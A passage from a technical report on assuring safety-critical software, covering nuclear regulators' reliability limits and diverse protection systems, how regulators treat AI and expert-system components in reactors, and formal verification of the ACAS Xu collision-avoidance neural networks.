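| 100, 100 and 2,800 | 0.0010 | 0.0149 |

Divisions with the same software fail together or not at all, so a test of the software in any one of Sizewell B's four divisions can count for all four. Divisions with different software could have a fault that only two of them share, and these might be the two with the fewest tests. Different software therefore gives a worse limit, even though engineers usually introduce it to make the system safer. Bishop and Povyakalo explain that they could give credit for the difference only if they knew what proportion of failures the divisions share, and that nobody can yet justify a figure.

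### Good production and independent checking

Nuclear regulators widely accept that assessing software involves more than testing the finished product, according to a common position that ONR publishes. In Britain, the assessment has two parts, which ONR calls production excellence and independent confidence-building.

Production excellence requires the developer to show that it made the system well, from the first specification to the installed equipment. The developer should follow current standards for safety software, run a modern quality-management system and test every function. People who took no part in the specification or design validate the complete system before it goes to the site. After installation, further tests show that it works with the actual plant. If the assessors find a weakness in the process, the developer has to do extra work to address it.

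In independent confidence-building, a team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished product, preferably by different methods. The team analyses the code without running it, reviews how the supplier designed and tested the program, and may run statistical tests like those at Sizewell B. For the most important systems, ONR also expects someone to translate the machine code back into a form that can be compared with the specification. This catches errors introduced when a compiler turns the programmers' code into machine code.

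The independent team should find almost nothing. If it finds many faults, ONR treats this as evidence against the production process. The developer must then correct the faults, look for similar errors elsewhere, and repeat enough of the independent checks. The theory of aviation certification described above treats late faults in the same way. ONR allows a strong result in either the production process or the independent checks to reduce what it expects of the other, but both have to be sound.

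The guide also sets a limit on the reliability that can be claimed for a single computer-based safety system. Even with good evidence in both parts, the lowest probability of failure that can be claimed is 10⁻⁴ per demand. Showing this by statistical testing with 99 per cent confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. For systems with less important functions, the limit is weaker, at 10⁻³ or 10⁻². The current edition dates from December 2023, with a major review due in December 2026. The 2008 edition, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems*, had the same 10⁻⁴ limit, and both editions allow for a better figure if software engineering improves enough.

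The limit of 10⁻⁴ is a judgement rather than a calculated result, and ONR bases it on factors such as the complexity of these systems and what current techniques can show. A fast program could complete the 460,000 tests needed for 10⁻⁵, but doubts about the simulator and the operational profile would remain. If the target is 10⁻⁷, a second system has to supply the remaining factor of 1,000.

### Why two failure probabilities may not simply be multiplied

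Multiplying 10⁻³ by 10⁻⁴ gives the probability that both systems fail on the same demand only if they fail independently. This means that a demand one system fails on must be no more likely than any other demand to make the other system fail. Having separate teams write separate programs without talking to each other may not achieve this.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs. If the versions had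 failed independently, two or more would have failed together on roughly 125 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these.

Critics objected that students had written the programs and that the task was small. Professional teams might well produce fewer faults, but it is less clear why their faults would be independent. Knight and Leveson later examined the faults with Susan Brilliant and found that programmers had sometimes made quite different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs. A vote among three versions was still more reliable on average than one version alone, but the improvement was much smaller than it would have been if the versions had failed independently.

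Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained the effect a year earlier, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder than others, and what is hard for one programmer is often hard for the next. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. Two teams that work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

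E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the result if the versions failed independently, and the variance measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, so versions written in this way can fail independently only in that case.

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.001 × 0.001 of inputs, or one in a million. But both can fail only on the hard inputs, where each has a one-in-ten chance of failing, so they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Once one version has failed, the input must be hard, so the other version's chance of failing rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

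Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that the opposite result is also possible. If two teams have to use different methods, the inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other. In the example, two versions whose hard inputs did not overlap would never fail together. This is the argument for building a second protection system from different technology, or making it react to different measurements. However, nobody can determine the overlap from a design, and measuring it would require observing joint failures, which should be far too rare for that.

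An assessor who assumes nothing about how far two systems' failures overlap can use Bishop and Povyakalo's formula. Suppose one protection system has passed 5,000 tests and another, with different software, has passed 46,000. Either can trip the reactor alone, so the protection fails only if both systems fail. The formula adds the tests together, for a total of 51,000. At 99 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the probability that both fail is then 4.6/51,000, or about 9 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor could assume that the systems fail independently, they could multiply the two separate limits and claim about 10⁻⁷.

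ONR considers it an open question, despite much research, whether anyone can show that two complex computer-based systems are independent enough to multiply their failure probabilities. If a plant needs a failure probability below 10⁻⁴, ONR therefore expects one of the two systems to be simple hardware, as at Sizewell B. It may accept two different computer-based systems as a special case, after a detailed examination that includes everything that could make both fail together.

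ONR is also wary of plants that combine small reliability claims from many systems. Three minor control systems that each fail on 30 per cent of demands would all fail together on 2.7 per cent if they were independent. ONR expects the claimed combined failure rate for such systems to be no lower than about 10 per cent, unless the operator treats each as a full safety system.

### A channel that may be perfect

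Littlewood and John Rushby's 2012 paper, *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems…*, describes a situation in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. Either of two channels can shut down the reactor alone. Channel A is complicated and probably has faults, while channel B is so simple that it may have none.

An assessor gives channel A a probability of failure on demand, p_A. For channel B, the assessor gives the probability that it is imperfect, p_B, meaning that there is at least one demand on which its design would make it fail. The protection fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. The probability of failure on a random demand is therefore at most

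p_A × p_B.

Multiplication works here because channel B is either perfect or imperfect before any demand arrives. If p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that the next demand defeats channel A. Hard demands that make A likely to fail might also make an imperfect B fail, which is the problem Eckhardt and Lee described. The result allows for this cautiously by assuming that an imperfect B fails on every demand that defeats A.

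Suppose p_A is 10⁻³ and an assessor is 99 per cent sure that channel B is perfect, so p_B is 10⁻². The protection then fails on at most one demand in 100,000. The assessor doesn't have to estimate how often B fails or how much its failures overlap with A's.

The argument holds only if channel B is simple enough for perfection to be believable and the assessor has evidence that it is perfect, such as a mathematical proof or a complete analysis of the logic. The requirements also have to be right. Perfection concerns only the design, so engineers have to deal with worn-out relays and broken wires separately.

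Another condition concerns the assessor's uncertainty, because in practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly. If the same doubt affects both, their average values may not be multiplied. The designers might have overlooked a type of accident, for example, so that neither channel would react to it. Littlewood and Rushby suggest giving such shared problems a probability of their own, here called D, and assuming that both channels fail if one exists. The limit then becomes

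D + (1 − D) × p_A × p_B,

where p_A and p_B are now the assessor's average estimates for the case without a shared problem. In the example, if D is one in a million, the limit rises only from 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If D is one in 10,000, it rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared doubt.

The theorem gives a sound reason for pairing a computer with a simple system, but it is hard to use it to show that Sizewell B's target is met. With a p_A of 10⁻³, a limit of 10⁻⁷ requires 99.99 per cent confidence that the secondary system's design is perfect and a D far below 10⁻⁷, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify either number.

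### AI components without a failure probability

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) sets out the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators' joint view of AI. The paper is neither a set of requirements nor formal guidance. It defines AI as technology that learns from data or experience, which excludes expert systems with hand-written rules.

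The regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts. An AI tool that helps engineers design a safety system could cause serious harm, but people have time to check its output. They have too little time to check an AI algorithm that controls or protects a reactor, so either the algorithm must work properly or more robust equipment must handle its failures.

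The regulators write that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They also think that most AI systems are so complex that testing alone cannot give any significant assurance of their safety. Both statements are a problem for the approach at Sizewell B, which began by assigning each part a failure probability.

Taken literally, the statement about failure probability is too strong. The test formula does not depend on how a program works internally, so it applies equally to a neural network whose training has finished. If such a network inspected 4,603 cracked welds and missed none, this would support a miss rate of at most 10⁻³ at 99 per cent confidence, provided the welds were an independent random sample of those the plant will have. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) outlines a reliability claim for AI based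 on conservative Bayesian inference, which the previous section described. But regulators lack a convincing way to show that the conditions for such claims hold. Engineers can list the kinds of accident a reactor protection system must handle and simulate each one, but nobody has a comparable list of everything that might cause a network to make errors when inspecting welds.

The regulators suggest that a system's integrity may have to come from its architecture instead. A conventional program can limit the AI component's inputs and outputs. If every output within the limits is safe, it matters much less why the component produced a particular one. For example, a network might recommend a pump speed while a simple circuit keeps the actual speed between two fixed values. Engineers can also isolate the component so that its failure does not spread, and monitor its performance and the plant.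 Aircraft designers similarly use a simple monitor that can take over from a learned component.

The regulators also favour dividing an AI system into small modules with well-defined functions. When something goes wrong, engineers can find the faulty module and contain the problem, whereas one large model is difficult to diagnose.

Littlewood and Rushby's result shows that this approach can leave the conventional part to meet the safety target alone. If nobody can justify a failure probability for the AI channel, a cautious assessor has to set p_A to 1. The upper bound on the whole system's failure probability is then p_B, the probability that the other channel is imperfect. The assessor could instead use a failure probability for the simple channel on its own, such as the 10⁻⁴ of Sizewell B's secondary system. In both cases the assessor gives the AI component no credit. This may be perfectly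 acceptable if the AI is meant to save money or give earlier warnings, but it doesn't help a designer who hoped that AI would make up for a weak protection system.

An AI component with no safety function can still make a plant less safe. In an example from the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, an AI system analyses turbine maintenance records and recommends doing less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, and each time the protection system may have to trip the reactor. If these demands double, the expected number of protection failures also doubles, even though the protection system itself is unchanged. Engineers who validated the maintenance tool only for its intended purpose could easily miss this.

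The regulators also warn about reusing modules. For example, a plant might want to take a vision system that detects fires in an auxiliary building with no safety role and install it in a room full of safety equipment. The system's training and tests may not have covered the conditions in the new room, even though the task appears to be the same. A network that inspects one type of metal weld may likewise do badly on another.

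This undermines the reuse of evidence, one of the main reasons to validate parts separately. For a conventional part, engineers can check the new site against the assumptions in the part's contract. A trained module's assumptions come partly from its training data, and engineers may not know, for example, that it relies on the colour of a wall. Moving the module also changes its operational profile. If the new room produces a kind of image that never appeared in the tests, the earlier results can't be used to estimate how often the module will fail on it.

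The evidence that a module is safe can stop applying even if the module stays where it is. The regulators point out that data from a plant may gradually stop resembling the training data. Retraining the network may correct this, but it can also introduce new errors. If operators use one model at several reactors, a single weakness could affect all of them.

### Exercises and advice since 2024

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has since tried out the reasoning on an imaginary case. Its RegLab project brings regulators, plant operators and technology companies together to discuss a new technology before anyone installs it. The first exercise concerned an AI system that looks for anomalies in live data from a nuclear plant. About 30 people met in Toronto in October 2025, according to the agency's *AI in nuclear operations*. The group wrote a mock case for the system's safety, security and environmental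 protection, and considered it in depth over two workshops.

The participants thought that such a system could detect problems early, improve safety margins and reduce costs. According to the summary in OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, they also concluded that explaining an AI system's output is not enough where safety is seriously at stake. An explanation may help an operator notice a bad recommendation, but it does not show how often bad recommendations occur. The participants still wanted several independent layers of protection and much better evidence about the quality of the data.

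The group examined a proposal to use AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. Because this would give up some safety margin based on the AI system's output, participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), their ideas included checking the output with fixed rules or a physics model, or using the AI system only to supplement a conventional analysis. They also suggested tight boundaries to stop the system from operating outside the conditions in its training data. These measures agree with the three regulators' advice, but the system was hypothetical, so the exercise could not show whether the safeguards would work. The final report recommends guidance on how to verify and validate AI, which suggests that the participants did not think existing standards were sufficient.

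ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a project with several British nuclear companies on two more concrete proposals, both for using AI to analyse images. The participants found no fundamental reason why the proposed approaches would conflict with British regulation, which sets goals and leaves operators to show how they will meet them. The findings are not an approval or ONR's formal position, and a separate team will assess any real application. ONR also notes that few nuclear plants anywhere use AI in operation, particularly to support safety functions.

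*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for ONR by the safety consultancy Adelard, mostly sets aside systems that continue to learn after installation. Assessors would have to show that every possible change in these systems' behaviour is safe, which Adelard thinks is probably infeasible in most cases. For networks that stay fixed, the study recommends analysing the hazards of the whole system, including the people who supervise it, before those of the AI component. At Sizewell B, engineers could give each part a target and then combine the results. With an AI component, they first need to know what the rest of the plant can tolerate, because a crack that the network misses may be harmless if a second inspection would find it but dangerous if the network's result is final.

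## Expert systems in nuclear plants: checking the rules apart from the program that applies them

The three nuclear regulators' definition of AI leaves out expert systems. Nearly thirty years earlier, the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American utilities' research body, had studied how to check those systems. Their contractor, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), produced eight volumes of guidelines in 1995, numbered NUREG/CR-6316. Expert systems should be better suited than neural networks to having their parts validated separately, because engineers can read the part that contains the knowledge.

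An expert system's knowledge base is a collection of facts and if-then rules about the plant. The inference engine is a general program that applies those rules. It compares the current readings with each rule's conditions. When all of a rule's conditions hold, the engine "fires" the rule and adds the conclusion to its list of facts, which may allow another rule to fire. Some engines also work backwards from a possible diagnosis to the readings that would confirm it. The interfaces, which are conventional software, bring in sensor readings and display advice to the operators.

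The inference engine contains nothing about reactors. Engineers can test it once and use it with many sets of rules, and they can correct a rule without changing the engine.

### Checking five rules

In a pressurised water reactor, hot coolant flows through thousands of thin tubes in a steam generator and boils the water around them. If a tube leaks, radioactive coolant gets into the steam. Suppose an expert system for operators has these rules:

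1. If coolant pressure is falling and radiation in the steam line is high, a tube is leaking.
2. If a tube is leaking, isolate the steam generator.
3. If coolant pressure is falling and radiation in the steam line is high, isolate the steam generator.
4. If the water level in the steam generator is low, feed it with water.
5. If the steam generator needs isolating, a tube is leaking.

A static check looks for problems in the rules without running the system. Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* defines four kinds of anomaly, and these five rules contain all four.

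Rule 3 is redundant. A checking program can find this by removing the rule, assuming that its conditions hold, and trying to reach its conclusion from the remaining rules. It succeeds here because rule 1 establishes that a tube is leaking and rule 2 then calls for isolation. The redundancy is harmless at first, but if an engineer later corrects rule 1 and forgets about rule 3, the old advice will remain. A program that only compares rules two at a time would miss the redundancy, because rule 3's conclusion follows only from rules 1 and 2 together.

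Rules 2 and 4 can conflict. KB-Reducer, a tool that began at AT&T Bell Laboratories, checks for conflicts by finding the combinations of readings that lead to each conclusion. "Isolate" follows from falling pressure with high radiation, and "feed" follows from a low water level. All three readings can occur together, and the system would then instruct the operators to close off a steam generator and to pump water into it. The tool can report this conflict only if someone has specified that the two actions are incompatible. In Preece's example, a basic checker can detect that "male" contradicts "not male", but it needs extra knowledge to detect a problem with "male" and "pregnant".

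Rules 2 and 5 are circular, since each one's conclusion is the other's condition. KB-Reducer detects this when it sorts the rules into levels. It puts rules that need only sensor readings at the bottom and every other rule above the rules it depends on, but rules 2 and 5 would each have to be above the other.

The rules also have missing cases. Three readings with two possible values each give eight combinations, and three of these lead to no conclusion. One is normal operation. Another is high radiation with steady pressure and a normal water level, which may mean a small leak that the plant's pumps can compensate for. The third is falling pressure with the other two readings normal. This may mean that a pipe has broken inside the reactor building, but the system would give no advice.

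As the normal-operation case shows, an engineer has to examine each anomaly to decide whether it is a fault. Real systems contain many anomalies. Preece reports in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* that a checker called COVER found 66 anomalies, 40 of them conflicts, in a British health-planning system with 405 rules and similar elements.

### A consistent rule that is false

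Suppose the system has a sixth rule: if the pressuriser is nearly full, reduce the emergency injection of coolant. The pressuriser is a tank that keeps the coolant under pressure, and its water level normally shows how much coolant the circuit contains. The sixth rule does not contradict or repeat any of the others and creates no loop, so a static check would not flag it.

Operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania followed this rule on 28 March 1979. A relief valve at the top of the pressuriser had stuck open and coolant was escaping through it. Steam forming elsewhere in the circuit pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level gauge read high while the reactor was losing coolant. The operators therefore cut back the injection, and about half of the core melted. The rule needed another condition, such as the coolant being well below its boiling point.

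No expert system gave this advice at the plant, but one built in 1978 from interviews with operators could easily have contained the same rule. *Validating Underlying Knowledge*, a chapter on testing expert systems, warns that even correctly encoded knowledge will probably produce errors if the expertise behind it is wrong. It recommends using unvalidated knowledge only where mistakes would have no serious consequences.

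### What the 1995 guidelines split

SAIC surveyed existing practice and found that developers of expert systems checked their systems much less than developers of conventional software did. Most expert system developers waited until the system was complete and then tested it on whatever cases came to mind, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* (1995).

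Before this survey, SAIC had reviewed the conventional techniques for checking software. It identified 153 techniques and 52 types of defect they might catch. According to EPRI's edition of the user's manual, at least 21 techniques could detect any given defect. These techniques worked well for the inference engine and the interfaces, which are ordinary programs, but not for the knowledge base. For the knowledge base, the EPRI summary describes extensions of the existing methods, including a check on the meaning of the rules and a way to generate test scenarios from them. The survey had also found four static methods for rule-based systems that were missing from conventional practice.

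Under the guidelines, the amount of checking depends on the system. Engineers first identify the stage of development (requirements, design or implementation). They then decide whether they are testing the complete system or one component, such as the knowledge base or the inference engine. Finally, they put the system in one of three classes according to its complexity and how much depends on its working correctly. Class 1 is the strictest. A program that tells operators which emergency procedure to follow would need more checking than one that schedules pump maintenance.

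These three answers determine which of 16 packages applies. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fifth volume, each package gives an ordered list of methods, the qualifications the checkers need, and the criteria for accepting or rejecting the system. The same system can therefore get conventional tests for its engine and special checks for its rules.

### Do the checks help people find faults?

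The fourth volume reports an experiment on this question. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes it as the first known behavioural experiment on any verification or validation method. Twenty people took part over three days. They came from three nuclear utilities, the NRC's training centre, the University of Maryland, the contractor EG&G Idaho and SAIC itself.

The experiment used two real expert systems. One helped operators of boiling water reactors follow emergency procedures, and the other assessed the safety of pressurised water reactors. The researchers planted faults in both and assigned ten people to each. The participants learned four methods and used them in sequence. Some methods involved grouping the requirements and tracing them to elements of the knowledge base, and others involved inspecting the knowledge base directly for errors. Half of the people working on each system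 used the best manual versions, and the other half also received the results of automated tools.

One tool was VERITE, an improved version of COVER. The other, MetaCheck, did not exist as a working program; the researchers simulated the output of a more advanced checker that also used engineering information about the two systems.

Preece reports that the groups with tools found almost twice as many faults as those without, took 18 per cent less time and raised half as many false alarms. They correctly identified 59 per cent of the planted faults with VERITE and 69 per cent with MetaCheck. According to EPRI's summary, the tools significantly improved the detection of every type of defect.

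This is good evidence that people should not check rules unaided, but weaker evidence for any particular detection rate, because each group working on a system had only five people and MetaCheck's score depends on how realistic the simulation was. The experiment also did not cover testing, in which people run the system and examine its answers.

Even the better detection rate, 69 per cent, leaves many faults undetected. If each fault had that chance of being found, independently of the others, the chance of finding all of them would be 33 per cent for a system with three faults and 2.4 per cent for a system with ten. Such a check alone could not justify high confidence that a knowledge base has no faults.

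Combining methods helps to find more faults. In *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet tested a consistency checker, a completeness checker and a program that generated test cases on a 207-rule system for managing satellite batteries. People with experience of building such systems had planted about 25 faults in each of three copies. Together, the tools revealed just over 61 per cent of the faults in the copy where they did worst. In every copy, at least half of the faults they revealed were each found by only one tool. For example, the completeness checker was good at noticing missing rules, and the consistency checker caught every duplicated rule.

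Wrong numbers were the hardest faults to find. If a rule should react when pressure falls below 13 megapascals but someone has typed 12, the rule is still consistent. Neither static checker could detect such an error, and the test generator did not try values close to the limits in the rules. The results may be somewhat optimistic, because Preece and colleagues had a correct version of the system to compare with the faulty ones, whereas developers of a new system have to get the right answers from experts.

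For a small system, testing may work better than static checking. In a University of Minnesota experiment that Preece reviews, a simple static checker found 19 to 38 per cent of the faults, depending on when in development they arose, while manual testing found 54 to 92 per cent. But that system had only 41 rules, and testers could try every case. Preece concludes that the evidence on all these methods is very limited.

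### Testing the complete system

The last step in the guidelines is to run the complete system through realistic situations. The sixth volume, by Mirsky, Hayes and Miller (1995), calls these validation scenarios and sorts them by where the right answers come from:

| Type | Source of the right answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Measurements from working reactors | Instruments drift, and most data come from normal operation |
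| Test | Experimental facilities | The facilities are usually smaller than a real plant |
| Basics | Textbook solutions | Real plants are rarely so simple |
| Code | An accepted program for the same job | That program may have errors too |
| Licensing | Cases that regulators require or recommend | They are deliberately pessimistic |
| Regression | Cases that an earlier version passed | They say little about new functions |

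For new software, engineers should choose from the first five types in the order shown, which puts the evidence closest to a real plant first. They must include any applicable licensing cases, although these come last. When engineers modify an existing program, regression cases come first to show that the changes have not damaged anything else.

The Three Mile Island accident shows why plant data deserve this priority. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the injection. The reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. A scenario based on that event could have exposed the false rule 18 months before the accident.

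Mirsky and colleagues found no regulation or standard that specifies how many scenarios a validation should use. In the 39 nuclear software validations they surveyed, the number ranged from 2 to about 3,860, and most used between 10 and 70.

The researchers tried their procedure on the two systems from the experiment. A version of System A, the adviser on emergency procedures, was in use at the Kuosheng plant in Taiwan. The NRC used System B, which monitors the functions that keep a reactor safe, in its emergency centre. For System A, the researchers chose ten licensing cases and six plant events, including the failure of some control rods to insert fully at Browns Ferry in 1980. For System B, they chose eight plant events, six textbook cases and twelve licensing cases. One of the plant events was a steam-generator tube rupture at Ginna in 1982, which would test the kind of reasoning in rules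 1 and 2. One of the textbook cases was a relief valve stuck open.

The trial ended with these lists and did not measure how well either system performed. Mirsky and colleagues called the procedure effective because it produced suitable scenarios, though an experienced nuclear engineer had to make the final choice. Even if System B had passed all 26 scenarios and these had been a random sample of real events, the result would show only that its failure probability was below about 16 per cent, at 99 per cent confidence. In fact, engineers picked the scenarios for being difficult, which makes them better at revealing faults but unsuitable for estimating a failure rate.

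The volume also proposes a method that takes less work, which nobody had tried at the time. A program would follow a chain of rules and describe each step in words, and an expert would object to anything unreasonable. The program could also look for missing conditions. If several later rules apply only when the coolant is below its boiling point, but rule 6 omits this condition, the program would show the expert rule 6 with the added statement that the coolant is boiling. An objection from the expert would show that rule 6 needs the condition.

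### Where the split stops helping

Separating the engine from the rules lets engineers use well-established methods on most of the software and concentrate on the knowledge base. But the rules can depend on one another, because any rule's conclusion may be a condition of another rule. Checking each rule alone would not have found any of the four anomalies above. There are also many combinations to check, since 207 rules form 21,321 pairs and about 1.46 million groups of three.

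The check on the rules also depends on assumptions about the engine. KB-Reducer treats every rule whose conditions hold as able to fire, but many engines choose among them. If an engine read the rules in order and stopped at the first action, then with falling pressure, high radiation and a low water level it would advise isolating the steam generator. If someone moved rule 4 to the top, the engine would advise feeding the generator instead, although no rule had changed. Preece notes that this kind of static check is less effective for systems whose rules work like a step-by-step program. In the terms used earlier, the knowledge base and the engine need a contract that covers the order in which rules fire.

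Checking the rules and the program separately cannot show whether the rules are true of the plant. That requires experts, plant data and tests of the complete system.

### Rules and neural networks together

Interest in rule-based systems has returned in aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) has proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, with comments due by 12 August 2026. The proposal extends the agency's technical guidance to symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit symbols such as facts and rules. Symbolic AI includes expert systems, so the same expert system could count as AI in an aircraft but not in a reactor.

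Some newer systems combine a neural network, which turns camera images or other raw data into facts, with explicit rules that draw conclusions from those facts. Engineers can still check the rules for conflicts and missing cases, but the conclusions may be wrong if the network supplies wrong facts.

Testing the combined system may not show whether those facts are right. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Teso and colleagues, 2023) describes a driving system with the rule that a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If developers train the network only on whether the car should stop, it may learn to report pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops every time, so the error does not show up in the results. If developers then put the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into a pedestrian,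 even though both sets of rules are correct. Labelling pedestrians and red lights separately in the training images makes this less likely. With similar labels on the test images, engineers can also check the network's facts before the rules use them.

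## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks: what a proof about one component establishes

Some neural networks are small enough for a computer to prove how they will behave across a range of inputs. The networks studied most in this way are from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone when to turn to avoid another aircraft. In 2017, researchers proved several sensible properties of these networks. In 2022, others found that a drone following the networks' advice exactly could still collide with an aircraft flying in a straight line.

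### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, belongs to a family meant to succeed TCAS, the system on all large airliners. Once a second it takes in seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. It then gives one of five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is needed, and a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

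The designers set a penalty for a near-collision and smaller penalties for things like unnecessary alerts, and modelled how the two aircraft might move. A computer then worked out the expected penalty for each of the five pieces of advice in each situation and stored the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up the situation and picks the advice with the lowest expected penalty, rather than following rules written by a person.

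*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the table's size as more than 2 gigabytes, and Pagetti (2023) gives it as 4. Computers certified for aircraft have little memory, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until vertical separation is lost (nine values). Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 units and produces five scores. Each has 13,305 adjustable numbers, and the roughly 600,000 in all 45 networks fit into less than 3 megabytes.

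### How a verifier checks a network

Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, then adds the results and a constant to get a sum z. It outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. This function, max(0, z), is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

To verify a network, engineers state a property as a range for each input and an output that must not occur for any inputs within those ranges. One property for ACAS Xu covers an intruder 250 to 400 feet away, between 11 and 23 degrees to the left of the drone's nose and flying towards it. The forbidden output is any advice other than "strong right". A program called a verifier then searches the ranges for an input that produces the forbidden output. If it finds one, the property is false. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property for every input in the ranges, which testing could not do.

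The search would be easy if the units were linear, because linear programming, a standard method, could quickly find the lowest score in the range. A ReLU outputs z when active and zero when inactive, and each case is linear. Once the verifier assumes a case for every unit, the whole network is linear. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the verifier has to rule out nearly all of them without examining them.

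A network with three units shows how this works. Its input x runs from −1, for an intruder on the left, to 1, for an intruder on the right. Its output y is the score for "clear of conflict". A low score makes this advice more likely, so suppose the property forbids any y below 0.5. The units and the output are

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

c = max(0, x + 3)

y = c − a − b.

The verifier first bounds each unit. Since x + 3 lies between 2 and 4, unit c is always active and equals x + 3. Units a and b each lie between 0 and 1. Taking the worst value of each unit gives y ≥ 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which is too low to prove the property. The bound is too pessimistic because a and b can't both be 1 for the same input, as a is 1 only when x is 1 and b is 1 only when x is −1.

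The verifier therefore splits the problem into the two cases of unit a:

- If a is active, x is at least 0. Then b is 0, and y = (x + 3) − x = 3.
- If a is inactive, x is at most 0. Then b is −x, and y = (x + 3) + x = 3 + 2x. Its lowest value is 1, at x = −1.

The score never falls below 1, so the property holds. Three units have eight combinations of cases, but the verifier had to examine only two. If the property had required a score of at least 1.5, the second case would have produced a counterexample at x = −1.

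### Reluplex and its successors

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It starts with values that may break the ReLU rule at some units, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only if repeated repairs fail. After it had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds on the units' values often determined which case applied to each of the others.

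Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these seven:

| Situation and required advice | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
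| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the drone: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

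Reluplex also proved the other three properties, each for a single network, in between 5.5 and 50 hours.

The counterexample to the last property in the table was a real fault: the network disagreed with the original lookup table on that input. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. Here the error was in the property rather than the networks, so the value of a proof depends on somebody having validated the property.

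Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers have nevertheless become much faster. Researchers compare them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that three of the 13 tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. Researchers created one of the three, Vibecheck, in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

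The 2026 competition included a network with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, but only 38 of 60 on a set of deliberately difficult image classifiers. The usual property for an image classifier is also much weaker than those for ACAS Xu. It requires that the label stay the same when every pixel of a particular photograph changes by a small amount, such as 2 steps on a scale of 255. Proving this for one photograph of a lorry does not show that the network will recognise a lorry in a different photograph.

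### From one decision to a whole encounter

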